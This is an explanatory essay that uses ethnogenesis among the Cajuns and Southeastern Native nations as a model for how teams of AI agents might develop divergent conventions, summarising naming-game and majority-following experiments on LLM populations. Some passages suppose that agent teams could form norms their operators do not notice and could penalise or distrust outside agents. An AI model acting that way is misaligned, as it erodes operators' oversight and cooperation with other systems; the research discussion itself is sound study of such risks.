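# Ethnogenesis as a model for how groups of AI agents might come to differ

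## How ethnic groups divide and merge, and what would count as the same in AI

Ethnogenesis is the formation of a new ethnic group. An ethnic group is a set of people who identify with one another because they believe they share something that sets them apart, such as ancestry, language, religion, customs, a homeland, a history, or the way others have treated them. New groups form when part of an existing group grows apart from the rest until its members see themselves as a separate people, or when several groups join and come to see themselves as one. The Cajuns of Louisiana formed through both processes.

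Endogamy, or marrying only within one's own group, can help to split a people by keeping children inside the group, along with its names, speech and habits. Isolation can also help, because a subgroup with little or no contact with the population it came from can change its habits with no outsiders to copy or to object. Groups can merge through panethnicity, a wider identity that joins formerly separate ethnic groups. These groups may keep their own identities within it, as when Korean Americans and Vietnamese Americans are also Asian Americans.

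Groups of AI agents raise a similar question. An agent is an AI model set to work on a task with tools and some freedom to choose its steps. Companies now run agents in teams that exchange messages and leave notes for one another. If one team had little contact with the others, or learned only from its own members, might it develop norms that the others could not work with? Researchers have studied several parts of the comparison with ethnogenesis separately, but nobody appears to have worked it out in full.

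### The Cajuns: separation, then merger

The Cajuns descend from French colonists who settled Acadia, in what are now Canada's Maritime provinces, in the 1630s. About 350 immigrants formed the core of the colony, and nearly half of its recruits came from one small area of western France. Few newcomers arrived after 1654. *Genetics of the Acadian People* (Carl Brasseaux, 1999) describes how the founders' descendants married one another for four generations and absorbed later arrivals by marriage, so that by the 1670s the colony had become something like one large clan. The colonists also had to work together, because farming the coastal marshes required dikes that no family could build alone.

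In 1755 the British, who had taken the colony, began to deport the Acadians. About 3,000 exiles eventually reached Louisiana, according to 64 Parishes' *Cajuns*, an encyclopedia entry on the group. Most went on marrying other Acadians. Brasseaux found that 83 percent of Acadian grooms and 76 percent of Acadian brides did so from 1785 through 1803. They did this partly out of affection for the old community, and partly because the white Creoles, the established French-speaking elite, arranged marriages within their own class, while the Acadians stood at the bottom of white society. Louisiana law also divided each estate equally among the heirs, which split a family's riverfront land into narrower strips and left relatives living side by side. Catholics who wanted to marry a cousin had to pay the Church for permission, and Acadians received 60 percent of all such permissions in Louisiana and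 the Floridas between 1786 and 1800. One applicant from Iberville explained in 1796 that nearly everybody there was Acadian and related.

The Acadian exiles' way of life changed a great deal in Louisiana, as Brasseaux describes in *Metamorphosis of Acadian Society in Late-Eighteenth-Century Louisiana*. Wheat would not grow in the subtropical climate, so they planted maize and ate cornbread instead of wheat bread. Cotton replaced flax, and corn soup and gumbo replaced the winter soup of turnips and cabbage. Cellars flooded, so families built sheds instead. They also raised their houses on piers and added open galleries to cope with the heat. But they still called their new home New Acadia and still married other Acadians.

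The merger came later, after the Civil War ruined the Louisiana economy in the 1860s and many white families who had looked down on the Acadians ended up farming rented land beside them. Intermarriage spread, and Acadians and their neighbours of French, Spanish and German descent became a new group, the Cajuns. Typical Cajun surnames now include Romero and Schexnider as well as LeBlanc. The musician Dennis McGee, quoted in 64 Parishes, regarded McGee as a French name because everyone he knew called McGee spoke French.

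From marriage records, Brasseaux puts the rate of marriage within the group at about 80 percent for 1785–1803, 57 percent for 1855–60 and 45 percent for 1900. Much of the fall came before the war, so the war cannot explain all of it. The later figures also rest on surnames. They count the daughter of an Acadian mother and a German father as an outsider, even if she grew up in an Acadian household, so they probably make the group look as if it was dissolving when it was partly absorbing its neighbours. The merger also has no clear date. According to the publisher's summary of *Acadian to Cajun* (Brasseaux 1992), the old distinctions were losing their validity by 1877, but in the 1999 talk Brasseaux said intermarriage became commonplace nearer the First World War and thought some boundaries had survived to the present.

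### The composite nations of the Southeast

When Spanish soldiers crossed what is now the southeastern United States in 1540, they met dozens of chiefdoms, societies in which a hereditary elite ruled from towns with large earthen mounds. By about 1730 all of these chiefdoms had disappeared, and war, epidemics and slave raids had reduced the Native population from perhaps 500,000 to 90,000. The survivors formed the nations known from later history, including the Creek, the Choctaw and the Catawba. Ethridge (2009), in *The New South*, calls these nations "coalescent societies" because people of different cultures and languages had moved and banded together.

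Many groups joined together out of fear. Garrett Wright, reviewing Robin Beck's 2013 book on the Catawba, reports Beck's argument that disease mattered less than the arrival of slave raiders with European guns. The old chiefdoms had depended on tribute in maize. Once the raids began, safety mattered more than tribute, and groups such as the Waxhaws, Esaws and Sugerees, which had suffered attacks by the same raiders, formed alliances along the lower Catawba River.

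The groups they formed were often loose. The Creek nation consisted of 30 to 60 towns, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Creeks in Alabama*, and took in Yuchi, Shawnee, Chickasaw and Natchez refugees. The name "Creek" came from English traders, who used it as a convenient label for people from many towns. The people themselves identified first with their town. Bryan Rindfleisch's article for George Washington's Mount Vernon quotes a British official who in 1764 compared the towns to "so many Different Republicks which form one State". The towns could still act together. In 1718 the headman Brims committed them to end their internal conflicts and to negotiate with the French, English and Spanish at once, which gave the Creeks leverage over all three. The Creek case is closer to panethnicity than to the Cajun kind of merger, because people still used their older identities every day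 under the new one.

The Catawba Nation, which NCpedia also describes as an amalgamation of different peoples, shows that groups can share a name without changing much else. The trader James Adair reported that in about 1743 it had almost 400 warriors and more than twenty dialects. AccessGenealogy's *Kataba Indian Tribe* treats Adair's wider account of the confederacy with caution, because the only vocabularies available came from the Catawba and from the Woccon, a people near the North Carolina coast. But archaeological evidence also points to differences within the nation. Fitts (2015) studied remains from two mid-eighteenth-century Catawba settlements and found that the arrival of refugee groups had not changed everyday practice uniformly. Variation in the pottery suggests that women taught the craft within their own households, or among families living near the wife's kin.

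The Acadian and Catawba histories show that the size of the difference in behaviour between two groups does not measure how separate they are, though it would be easy to assume so with AI. The Acadians remained one people after replacing their crops, cloth, food and houses, and Catawba households belonged to one nation while keeping different ways of making pots.

### Planned or unplanned, inherited or made

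Ethnogenesis is passive when nobody intends it. Families move, a dialect shifts, neighbours begin to intermarry, and after some generations there is a new people. It is deliberate when someone tries to create a separate identity, as when nineteenth-century Finnish nationalists campaigned to make the peasants' language an official national language. The two often combine. No one planned the marriages that produced the Cajuns, but in 1968 the Louisiana legislature set up a council to promote French. The council later championed Cajun pride and backed a lawsuit that won the Cajuns federal recognition as an ethnic group. Creek leaders around 1800 adopted a National Council and a written constitution, partly to deal with the United States as one nation with another.

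This distinction applies fairly easily to AI. A company could deliberately form a group by giving its agents a common name and instructing them to distrust everyone else's agents, and the group's origin would be obvious. Passive formation is more interesting because the operators might not know that it had happened.

Scholars also disagree about what an ethnic group is. Primordialists hold that ethnic groups are old and real, held together by ties of blood, language or territory that a person receives at birth. Constructivists hold that people make and remake ethnic groups, often recently and often while believing them to be ancient. Max Weber, an early source of the constructivist view, argued that a group creates the belief in its common bond, rather than the reverse. Most scholars since the 1960s have leaned towards constructivism. The anthropologist Fredrik Barth added that the boundary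 between two groups can survive steady contact between them.

There is a current dispute of this sort about the Cajuns. Some Louisianans regard "Cajun" as an invention of the late 1960s. In Bayou Teche Dispatches' *Why Do Cajuns Identify as Cajuns (And Not as Creoles?)* (2025), the historian Shane Bernard replies that the word was in print as an ethnic label in French by 1851 and in English by 1862, and that geneticists have identified a distinctive Cajun genotype. The dates are good evidence against the 1960s story. The genetic finding is less decisive than it seems, because a constructivist can explain it as the result of people who regarded one another as kin marrying one another for two centuries. It also seems a mistake for either side to treat a recent identity as fake, since even a sixty-year-old identity can affect whom people marry.

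Constructivism is the better-supported view of the human cases above, and the comparison with AI is worth making only under that view. If ethnic ties come from birth and blood, agents have none, but if they come from a boundary that members draw and act on, whether agents draw one is an empirical question. The political scientist Kanchan Chandra takes a stricter position, reserving "ethnic" for identities that depend on a belief in common descent. By that standard, a group of agents with its own customs might resemble a profession or a club more than a people.

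### What a population of agents consists of

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, so a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Each running copy is called an instance.

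All instances of a model share the same weights, but each has its own context, the text it can currently see, including its instructions, the messages it has received and the documents it has opened. Instances with different contexts can behave very differently, and even those with identical contexts often differ slightly because the software usually chooses each next piece of text partly at random. When a task ends, the context normally disappears and the weights remain unchanged.

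An instance passes nothing on to later instances by itself. With stored memory, software saves notes from one task in a file or database and places them in the context of a later instance, which can then act on experience it never had. Training can also pass things on. Developers often take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on new examples. The models that descend from one base form a lineage.

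A multi-agent deployment is a set of instances, of one model or several, that an operator runs together. Suppose twenty of them maintain the software of an online shop. One plans the work, some write code, others check it, and all of them read and add to a shared file of notes. A habit peculiar to this team could be stored in the weights, the operator's instructions, the messages between members, or the notes. The location matters because deleting one file would end a habit stored only in the notes, which is easier than removing any human custom.

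Isolation has a fairly direct counterpart in a team of agents that exchanges no messages or files with others. The counterpart of endogamy is looser, because agents do not marry. The nearest equivalent is learning only from members of one's own group or lineage, as when a team reads only its own notes or developers train a model on text that its predecessors wrote.

### Conventions and norms

People standing on London Underground escalators keep to the right. This is a convention, a shared choice among options that would work equally well if everyone took them. Passengers have a strong reason to stand on the right at rush hour because others do, but they would have no reason to prefer either side if they were alone.

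A norm is a shared expectation of how members of a group should behave, backed by approval or sanction. Waiting one's turn for the ticket machine is a norm. People can gain by pushing in, at least for the moment, and they hold back partly because they might be told off. Conventions can also become norms. When commuters start to tut at a tourist who blocks the left side of the escalator, standing on the right has become an obligation to one another, although the choice of side is still arbitrary.

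Among agents, the format of a date is a convention. A team that writes the day first and a team that writes the month first can both work without trouble until they share a calendar, where one reads 5/12 as 5 December and the other as 12 May. A team's format becomes a norm if the agents that check its work begin to reject entries in the other format or report whoever wrote them. A sanction here is any response that makes a behaviour less frequent or puts those who do it at a disadvantage, so the agents need not feel disapproval. A translation rule can often repair the errors that clashing conventions cause, but clashing norms are harder to resolve because each side penalises the other for conduct that its own members expect.

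### Four tests for a group

Four conditions separate a group, in the sense relevant to ethnogenesis, from a mere collection of agents:

1. Difference: its members behave differently from other agents in the same situation.
2. Persistence: the difference outlasts the individual members.
3. Recognition: members can tell who belongs and who does not.
4. Treatment: members treat outsiders differently from one another.

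Difference alone does not make two groups separate peoples, even when it lasts. Any two sets of agents will differ in something, if only because of the randomness in how they produce text, and a researcher who measures enough habits will always find one that divides them. Among the Acadians who settled in Louisiana, those on the prairies raised cattle, while those along the Mississippi grew corn and kept pigs. By 1803 the average ranch in one prairie district had 125 head. Most of the ranchers came from the cattle country of old Acadia and most of the river farmers from its grain country, so the contrast Brasseaux described was older than the exile. The two groups met the conditions of difference and persistence, but both still counted as Acadians.

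An experimenter can easily test whether a habit persists in a group of agents by replacing the members one at a time with fresh instances that have empty contexts. If the newcomers take up the habit from the messages and notes around them, the group is passing it on. If each newcomer instead gets the habit from an operator's instruction, the behaviour will last as long as the operator keeps supplying that instruction. This is easy to misread as the group passing on the habit, when the group has played no part.

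Evidence of recognition has to come from the members' conduct. They must tell insiders from strangers more reliably than chance, by a name, a turn of phrase or some other sign. A label applied by outsiders is not enough. "Creek" began as the traders' word, and in 1700 it would have been a poor guide to whom a person from one of the towns considered their own. The Creek case also suggests that recognition can differ by level, strong for the town and weaker for the nation. The same may hold for an agent that belongs to a team within a company's larger fleet.

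The cleanest way to test whether an agent treats groups differently is to send it the same request twice, changing only the sender's apparent membership. Louisiana's Creoles would have shown a difference in any such test. An 1881 federal census study, which Bernard quotes in Bayou Teche Dispatches, recorded that they "will not share their distinction" with the descendants of the Acadian exiles. But different treatment need not be hostile or extend to everything. The Acadians along the Mississippi had good reason to hate the English, yet they smuggled corn, pork and eggs to English merchants for years because the prices were good, and kept marrying Acadians. Testing only how they traded would not have revealed the boundary between them and the English.

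The supporters of a football club could meet all four of these conditions, so the conditions alone do not pick out ethnic groups. Members of an ethnic group usually also believe in a common origin, and the closest thing agents have to an origin is their lineage. Two models can share a base model without either treating the other differently because of it, so a family tree drawn up by their developers would establish descent but not recognition or treatment.

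## Isolation and the drift of conventions

Surnames show how chance alone can make two separated groups differ. Suppose fifty men live in a village where sons take their father's surname. Some men have several sons and others have none, and a name dies out when the last man who bears it has no sons. If nobody moves in, the village will eventually have one surname left. A second village that started with the same mix of names will also end up with one, quite possibly a different one, even though nobody in either village preferred any name. Geneticists call this drift. It affects anything people copy without regard to its merits, including many words and some customs.

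Agents in an isolated team also copy one another, for instance when a newcomer adopts the date format in the team's notes. The team's conventions may drift the way surnames do, depending on how agents choose what to copy.

### Wright's island model

The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how much migration it takes to hold drift in check. His island model consists of many groups of equal size, each of which exchanges some members with the others in every generation. For a trait that passes from one parent only, like a surname, the model gives

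F ≈ 1 / (1 + 2Nm)

Here N is the number of people in each group who can pass the trait on, and m is the fraction of them who come from other groups each generation. F measures how far the groups have separated, from 0, when every group has the same mix of variants, to 1, when each group has a single variant and all the variation lies between groups.

The formula comes from tracing two men of the same village back through their fathers. In any generation, the chance that they share a father is 1/N, and the chance that one of them came from outside is about 2m. F is the chance that the two lines meet in a shared ancestor before either leads out of the village, which is 1/N divided by the sum of 1/N and 2m. Lecture slides from GTPB, a bioinformatics training programme, interpret F the same way for genes that come from both parents. Each person carries two copies of such a gene, so the 2 in the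 formula becomes a 4.

In a village of 50 men with m = 0.01, one man arrives every two generations and F is 0.5. With m = 0.1, five men arrive each generation and F falls to about 0.09, so a fairly small amount of contact prevents most of the divergence. F depends on the number of newcomers, not their share of the population. A town of 5,000 men also needs only five arrivals per generation to keep F at about 0.09, because large groups drift more slowly.

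Without any migration, F rises towards 1 however large the groups are. Course notes from the University of Utah derive the rule for genes. For a trait inherited from one parent, it becomes F = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^t after t generations, where N is the size of each group. In villages of 50 men, F reaches 0.5 in about 34 generations, or eight to nine centuries. A team that replaced every agent with a fresh instance each hour would go through 34 generations in a day and a half.

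A group can be isolated in one respect and open in another. In *Sex-Specific Genetic Structure and Social Organization in Central Asia*, Ségurel, Martínez-Cruz and colleagues (2008) sampled 780 men and compared DNA that passes from father to son with DNA that passes from mother to child. Among herding peoples such as the Kazakhs and Kyrgyz, a man marries a woman from another clan, and she moves to his home. Under the island model, the effective number of women who moved between these groups in each generation was about 22 times the number of men. Among Tajik farmers, who prefer to marry cousins, it was only about twice the number. Movement doesn't explain all of the herders' gap, because the model gives only the product of effective population size and migration rate, and Ségurel and colleagues found from other genes that more women than men had effectively contributed to the next generation.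 But the herders' groups had clearly drifted further apart in the male line than in the female. A team of agents could be in a similar position if it shared code with other teams but kept its notes private.

The island model assumes neutral copying, in which people adopt each variant in proportion to how often they encounter it. Language-model agents tend to conform instead. If 70 percent of the messages an agent sees use one format, it may choose that format nearly every time. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured the majority's influence separately from the model's own leaning towards one of two opinions, in groups of 20 to 500 agents running on GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 27B. In larger groups, the majority's influence was the same or slightly stronger, while the model's leaning tended to matter less.

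A group of conformists should agree sooner than a group of neutral copiers, and a few newcomers should have less effect on it, because they would adopt the local habit before they could spread their own. The island model therefore probably overstates how well occasional contact keeps teams of agents alike. However, the model also leaves out any bias that every group shares, and such a bias would make isolated groups more similar than drift predicts.

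### Faster change when languages split

Drift is gradual, but human languages appear to change faster around the time they split. In *Languages evolve in punctuational bursts*, Atkinson, Meade and colleagues (2008) used family trees of the Bantu, Indo-European and Austronesian languages to measure how much vocabulary had changed along each path from the common ancestor to a living language. Languages whose ancestors had split more often had changed more, even though all the paths within a family cover the same span of time. A steady rate of change would not produce this pattern. The researchers attributed 10 to 33 percent of the differences in vocabulary to bursts of change at the splits.

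A family tree can create this pattern artificially, because changes are easier to detect along a path with many branches. Atkinson's team corrected for this, as *Abstract Profiles of Structural Stability Point to Universal Tendencies* notes. *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life* (Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues, 2025) also found faster change at the point of division, in data ranging from proteins to the Indo-European languages. Even on the highest estimate, two-thirds of the change in vocabulary happened outside the bursts.

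Atkinson and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is a founder effect, in which a few people start the new community and their speech is not representative of the old one. The other is a wish to be distinct. Their example is Noah Webster, who published a dictionary of American English and wrote that "our honor requires us to have a system of our own".

Only the founder effect can occur without knowledge of the other group. Webster knew how the English spelled, and a community that has lost all contact with its relatives cannot try to differ from them. Isolation may even slow change. In a statistical study of the languages descended from Latin, *Adapting the AIS for geographic and phylogenetic research on language change dynamics* links greater isolation to keeping more of the Latin sounds and words, and more splits to more new vocabulary. An isolated team of agents could show a founder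 effect if its operator set it up with three members and a short file of notes. A burst like Webster's would require the team to know about the other teams.

### The naming game with AI agents

The best-known experiment on conventions among agents uses the naming game, in which players try to choose the same name as a partner. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, usually ran it with 24 agents, all instances of one model. In each turn, the software picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, including its partners' choices and its own score. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population, so no agent was instructed to bring the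 whole group into agreement.

The groups agreed anyway. At first several letters were about equally popular and most encounters failed, but then one letter quickly took over. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model except Llama 2, the oldest, the groups had a shared letter by round 15, with each agent getting a turn or two per round on average. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed, and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

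Some of the ten letters won much more often than others, whereas under neutral copying each should have won about equally often. Which letters won most often varied by model. Part of the explanation is that when agents had the whole alphabet, they usually started with A, and A won. But Ashery and colleagues also found collective bias, a population's tendency to settle on certain conventions even though its members show no preference when tested alone. When agents could choose only Q or M, each model picked the two about equally often on its first move, with an empty memory. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

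The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. With Llama 3.1, an agent whose first encounter succeeded almost always repeated its letter, and one whose first encounter failed switched letters 97.3 percent of the time. These habits favour neither letter. But an agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M on its third move 85 percent of the time. An agent with the mirror image of that history chose Q only 45 percent of the time. If the model had treated the letters alike, the two figures would have been equal. This asymmetry recurred over repeated encounters until the whole group used M.

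"No preference when tested alone" therefore means no preference on the first move. The asymmetry is a property of the model, and a researcher could find it in a single instance by giving it an invented history. Safety tests that begin with an empty context would miss it.

The researchers then tested how firmly a convention held. They started a group in complete agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest, next to the results of the 40 ordinary runs. The numbers of committed agents come from the raw counts in the 2024 preprint of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*.

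| Model | Runs that settled on M / on Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 / 0 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 / 0 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 / 14 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 36 / 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

With Llama 3, a single committed agent in a group of 48 could overturn Q, and with Llama 3.1 the group abandoned Q without any committed agents. Overturning M with Llama 2 took so many committed agents that they were no longer a minority. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a comparable experiment with people, in which researchers put computer players into ten groups as a committed minority of 15 to 35 percent. The tipping point was about 25 percent. Claude's threshold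 was close to that, but the models vary too much for the human figure to be much of a guide. The thresholds for agents also depend on a time limit, which was 30 rounds for most of the models, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

Forty flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time, so these runs alone do not establish that Claude had a collective bias between Q and M.

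All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 differed so much over the same two letters that none of the individual numbers should be assumed to hold for current models. Agents' tendency to follow the majority is more likely to have lasted, since it also appears in the 2026 measurements on GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.

### Whether the agents repeat their training data

Researchers have written about the naming game since the 1990s, and language models are trained on text that includes such work. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have recognised the game and followed the behaviour described in their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most of the models identified a coordination game and the best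 move after a success, which is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg point out that an outside observer cannot tell whether a group has formed a convention by itself or reproduced a result from the training data.

They also object that the experiment's software made agreement easy by cutting an agent's list of names down to the last one that had matched.

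In a *Reply* to the criticism, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether they were playing against one person or a whole population. Every answer was one person. This matters because sticking with the first name that works is good advice for a pair, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different names. They also argue that a model reciting a known result would not have given up an established convention under pressure from a minority, and that Llama 3.1 gave up Q without any pressure.

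The reply is strongest on collective bias. The theory of coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q, or for Llama 3.1 to prefer it more strongly than Claude does. The argument about minorities is weaker, because a player who had read all the literature would also switch after meeting enough partners who used the other letter. Later work by the same group does not seem to depend on the rule in the code. In the simulations reported in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), an agent forgot its oldest encounter when its memory was full, and populations still reached agreement in nearly all cases.

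Barrie and Törnberg's objection counts against using these agents as stand-ins for people, but it counts less against the comparison with ethnogenesis. If two isolated teams settle on different date formats, they will misread each other's calendars whether their readiness to coordinate came from game theory papers or elsewhere. People also learn from books, and Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students reached the textbook outcome of such games more often than others did.

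### How often two isolated groups end up different

Even when the members of each group agree among themselves, two groups may settle on different conventions. Suppose the groups have no contact, so the outcome in one cannot affect the other, and any given convention is as likely to win in one group as in the other. The chance that both groups settle on the same convention is then the sum of the squares of the conventions' probabilities of winning, and the chance that they differ is 1 minus that sum.

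If two isolated groups each settle on one of ten equally likely conventions, they will differ 90 percent of the time. If one convention instead has an 80 percent chance of winning and the other nine share the rest equally, the groups will differ only about 36 percent of the time, even though they are just as isolated. Both settle on the favourite in 64 percent of cases, and on the same one of the other nine in less than half a percent.

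For the runs with Q and M, the formula gives an estimate that two isolated groups of Claude agents would differ 45.5 percent of the time, close to the maximum of 50 percent for two options. The estimate for two groups of Llama 2 agents is 18 percent. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 it is zero, because all 40 groups chose the same letter. The estimate also depends on which letters are used. With F and J, Llama 3 groups chose F in 24 of 40 runs, so two of them would differ 48 percent of the time.

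Isolated copies of one model that share a strong bias may therefore develop the same conventions independently. A historian who found the surname Romero in two villages after centuries apart would suspect a migration, but two teams of Llama 3 agents that both used the name M would not be evidence of contact. Copies also behave alike in many settings outside naming games, so an investigator who found the same odd habit in two teams would have to rule out the shared model as the cause before concluding that one team had learned it from the other.

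Isolated teams are still likely to differ on some conventions, because a working team has many. Suppose each team has ten conventions, with two options for each, and the chance that two teams differ on any given one is 18 percent. If the conventions are independent of one another, the teams will probably match on most of them, but the chance that they differ on at least one is 86 percent.

Such a difference would be far from enough to make the teams separate peoples. It meets the condition of difference. It may also meet the condition of persistence, since the letters outlasted the agents' memories, which held only five encounters, although the same agents took part throughout. The experiment could not have produced recognition or different treatment of outsiders, because the agents had no information about who their partners were.

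### When the size of the group decides

Ashery and colleagues' groups were mostly the same size. Flint and colleagues varied the size and found that two populations of the same model, doing the same task, could settle on opposite words because one population was larger. They used eleven pairs of words with some social meaning, such as "her" and "his" or "man" and "woman", and four models, which are also old by now: Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1. The game was otherwise much the same.

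Running a real model for every move would have been too expensive in large groups, so the researchers obtained each model's probability of choosing each word in every possible state of memory and simulated the encounters from those probabilities. An agent that remembers five encounters with two possible words can be in only 1,365 states. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Shamim Quadir, who wrote about the study for City St George's, University of London. As a check, the 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* compared the stored probabilities with live answers from Phi-4 in 64 states of a shorter memory. They differed at the 5 percent level of significance in four states, about as many as chance would produce.

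Interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse it. Agents of all four models started with nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Group size had its clearest effect on the pair "straight" and "gay". A single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Smaller groups did not show this reversal.

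Size has this effect because it determines how much experience agents gather before the group agrees. In a small group, a word that gets an early lead soon fills nearly every agent's memory, and the group agrees within a few rounds. The outcome then depends mainly on luck and on what agents choose when their memories are empty. In a large group, no word can get ahead so quickly, so agents meet some partners who use one word and some who use the other. Their reactions to this mixed experience have time to take effect, and may favour a different word from their first choices. The same sort of asymmetry led groups of Llama 3.1 agents to settle on M.

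Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" was 59.9 percent with 3 agents, 72.0 percent with 10, 98.1 percent with 100, and practically 100 percent with 1,000. By the formula for isolated groups, two groups of 3 would settle on different words 48 percent of the time, two groups of 10 would do so 40 percent of the time, two groups of 100 about 4 percent, and two groups of 1,000 almost never. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

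Small groups also drift faster in Wright's model, but large ones can still diverge. Two large, isolated towns would lose surnames slowly and probably end up with different ones eventually. Two large populations of GPT-4o agents that start without a convention, however, will end up with the same word. Among isolated groups of agents, small teams are therefore the most likely to diverge. Companies often deploy agents in small teams, and a test on a large population would give false reassurance about them.

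There are limits to how far this carries over, because every population consisted of one model, any agent could meet any other, and the words had no connection with a task. The effects of size also appeared when agents could add short explanations of their choices, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals do too. Beyond a certain size, groups of Llama agents never agreed and kept using a mixture of "old" and "young", or of "less" and "more". A lasting mixture is different from a division into groups, although such a division can also arise inside a single connected population.

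The agents in these simulations also began with empty memories, whereas a real team may begin with notes that already contain its conventions. To see what would happen then, one can use the equation that Flint and colleagues give for an extremely large population:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the fraction of agents in memory state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after it meets an agent in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the double sum counts those entering it. When the two are equal for every state, the fractions stay constant. This happens when all agents agree on one word, provided that agents with only that word in memory always repeat it. The agreement is stable if the population returns to it after a few agents deviate.

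According to the preprint's calculations, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large GPT-4o population that started with the less favoured word would keep it, even though no such population would arrive at that word if it started with no convention. With Llama 3.1, agreement on "straight" was unstable, so a population that inherited that word would drift away from it. For models like GPT-4o, then, isolation preserves differences better than it creates them. Two large teams that started with different notes could stay different indefinitely, much as the Acadian ranchers and river farmers in Louisiana maintained a contrast that their families had brought with them.

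## How a connected population breaks into groups

A population can also divide without a barrier. Two villages whose people meet every market day may still use different words for the same tool, because people talk mostly within their own village. An operator of many AI agents decides how many there are, which ones exchange messages, and how much each one remembers. Researchers have varied all three to find out when a population keeps several conventions instead of settling on one.

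### Group size and the majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, tested whether agents could agree on a choice that had no right answer. Its 2024 preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, describes the task in detail. Half the agents start with opinion "k" and half with opinion "z". The software picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. Agents have no memory of earlier turns and get no reward for agreeing. The software swaps the two letters at random between turns to cancel out any preference a model has for one of them.

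Groups of 50 agents had about ten turns per agent. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo groups agreed in every run, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo groups never did. All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo roughly followed one formula:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the number of agents who support the first opinion minus the number who oppose it, divided by the size of the group. P is the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When β is 0, an agent is equally likely to choose either opinion.

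Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses k about 60 percent of the time, which matches k's share of the group. This is close to the neutral copying in Wright's island model. With β = 2, it chooses k 69 percent of the time, so k's lead tends to grow. With β = 0.5, it chooses k 55 percent of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. A group can therefore move towards agreement only if β is above 1.

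Physicists use the same formula for magnets. In the Curie–Weiss model, each atom points up or down and pulls on all the others, much as every agent sees the opinions of all the others. Here P is the chance that an atom points up, and β is the inverse of the temperature. In a cold magnet most atoms line up, but above a critical temperature random motion overcomes the pull and the magnetism disappears.

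Unanimity requires a majority force β greater than 1. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β) each time the software prompts it. A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, and this number falls to one when β = ½ ln N. De Marzo and colleagues obtain the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations in m. The threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, so larger groups need a stronger majority force. In most models, however, the force weakened as the group grew.

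The critical group size is the size at which the falling force meets the rising threshold. In larger groups, the expected time to reach agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents, so in practice they never agree. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

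### Newer models and the size limit

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may no longer have this limit. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gave the same prompt to six models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 reliably followed even narrow majorities, and their majority force did not decline in larger groups, while DeepSeek's stayed at about 1.9.

Itkin concludes that none of these three has a size limit, but uses β = 1 as the threshold. By the stricter test for unanimity, DeepSeek's force of 1.9 is enough for only about 45 agents. A much larger DeepSeek group would still have a clear majority, with about 3 percent of its agents dissenting at any time. The looser threshold also helps explain why Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents instead of 80.

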